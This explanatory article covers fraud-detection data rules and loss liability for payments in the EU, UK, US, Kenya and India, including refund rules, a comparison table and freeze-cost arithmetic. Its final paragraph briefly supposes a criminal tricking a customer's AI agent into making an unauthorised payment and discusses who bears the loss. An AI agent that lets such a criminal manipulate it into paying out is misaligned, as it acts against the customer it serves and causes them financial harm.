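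A bank that uses a check as proof of identity would find it awkward to argue that the check's error rate is too high to identify anyone *uniquely*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considers that the stricter rules cover both identifying someone among many people and confirming a claimed identity.

The new payments regulation would give banks a clearer legal basis for processing sensitive data, with safeguards, where necessary to provide payment services or comply with the regulation. They could store monitoring data only as long as necessary, and never more than five years after the customer leaves. A bank would find it hard to justify keeping a typing profile that long, because such profiles become noticeably less accurate within weeks.

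Banks will have to share some data on suspected fraud with each other, but not the customer's typical behaviour. This should reduce the damage from a leak, because one bank's profile of a customer wouldn't spread to the others. But a bank that has recorded a customer's genuine behaviour can't help another bank recognise an impostor.

A bank that is allowed to use behavioural data to detect fraud isn't automatically allowed to use it for lending. The GDPR limits the reuse of data for new purposes, and the payments regulation calls for technical limits on reuse. These limits matter for systems like Revolut's PRAGMA, which serve both fraud detection and lending.

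The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is even stricter. Lenders must assess applicants using relevant information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use the GDPR's special categories of data. A typing profile that identifies the borrower seems to be prohibited. Typing rhythm used only to predict default might not count as a special category, but the lender would still have to show that it provides relevant information about the borrower's finances.

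Other limits on loan apps arose because lenders misused borrowers' phone contacts. Kenya's 2022 rules bar digital lenders from using a borrower's contact list to send messages about late payments. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind two loan apps, nearly 3 million shillings for misusing people's names and contact details.

India's rules, which the Reserve Bank of India first issued in 2022, go further. Lending apps may not access a phone's files, contacts, call logs or telephone functions. They may use the camera, microphone or location once, to sign up a customer, and only with explicit consent. Lenders and their partners also may not store biometric data unless another law permits it. It is unclear whether a typing profile counts as biometric data under these rules.

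Google Play has prohibited personal-loan apps from accessing photos, contacts and precise location since 2023, so a loan app distributed there today would have access to much less data than the research app in the Kenyan experiment collected.

None of these limits prevents a lender from recording what happens inside its own app. Lenders may therefore rely more on app event data, which intrude less on borrowers' private lives. But many in-app habits are easy to change, so a lender that loses access to other data may have a score that is easier to game.

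### Who pays when a check fails

If a thief imitates the customer's typing or controls their phone to make a payment, the payment is unauthorised because the customer never agreed to it. If a scammer persuades the customer to pay, the payment is usually authorised. The table shows who normally bears the loss on a consumer's account.

| How the money was stolen | UK | EU now | EU under the new regulation | US |
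|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief or malware made the payment | Bank | Bank | Bank | Mostly the bank, if the customer reports it quickly |
| The customer paid someone posing as their bank | Banks, up to £85,000 | Usually the customer | Bank | Usually the customer |
| The customer paid someone posing as the police | Banks, up to £85,000 | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | Usually the customer |

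UK and EU banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, but they can refuse if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In the US, a customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, there is no limit on losses from later thefts that reporting it in time would have prevented.

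A bank might cite a passed behavioural check as evidence that the customer made the payment. Under the new EU regulation, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and passing authentication isn't necessarily enough. That rule seems right for behavioural checks, since people and software often succeeded in imitating a particular victim in laboratory tests. A bank would need other evidence, such as a confirmation on a separate device.

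In October 2024, the UK introduced compulsory refunds for many scams involving domestic bank transfers by consumers, very small businesses and charities. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, and may deduct up to £100 from the refund. A bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer's vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from the scam. UK banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they investigate.

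The new EU regulation covers a narrower group of scams. A bank must refund a consumer who was deceived by someone posing as that bank, for example by using its phone number or email address. According to The Portugal Brief, the customer has to report the fraud to the bank and the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal. This right doesn't apply if the scammer claimed to be a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser.

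Such a victim may still be able to get a refund. If the customer's bank can't show that both it and the recipient's bank checked the payment for fraud, it must refund the payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. A bank that checked the payment but missed the scam seems to have met the requirement to check. Courts may have to decide whether an obviously inadequate check counts, and the EBA's technical requirements could influence their decision.

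Current rules in Ireland leave customers with much of the loss from fraud. Users bore €84 million, or about three quarters, of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that payment firms there recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

These rules affect how much a bank gains from catching a scam. In the earlier example of a £2,000 fraud and a £100 cost for each wrongful freeze, freezing an account was worthwhile if at least 1 alert in 21 was correct. For the bank itself, that holds only if it would have to refund the whole loss. A UK bank that would pay half of the refund saves only £1,000, so the threshold is

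100 / (100 + 1,000) = 1 in 11.

If the customer bears the whole loss, the freeze saves the bank no money, however accurate the alert. The bank may still act to protect its reputation or keep the customer, but it would not save on refunds by paying for software that detects coaching.

US businesses have less protection than consumers. Under the commercial code that the states have adopted, a bank can often leave a business with the loss from a fraudulent transfer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. A behavioural check could help a bank show that its procedure was reasonable, and so leave the business with the loss even when the check failed to detect the thief.

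AI agents make it harder to judge whether a customer authorised a payment. Under US rules, when a consumer gives someone else the means to use an account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. If the same rule applies to the company behind an agent, a customer who shares a password with that company could have to pay for the agent's mistakes. In the EU, if a criminal tricked the agent into making a payment, the customer could argue that the criminal had initiated it without the customer's consent. The bank might reply that sharing the password was gross negligence.
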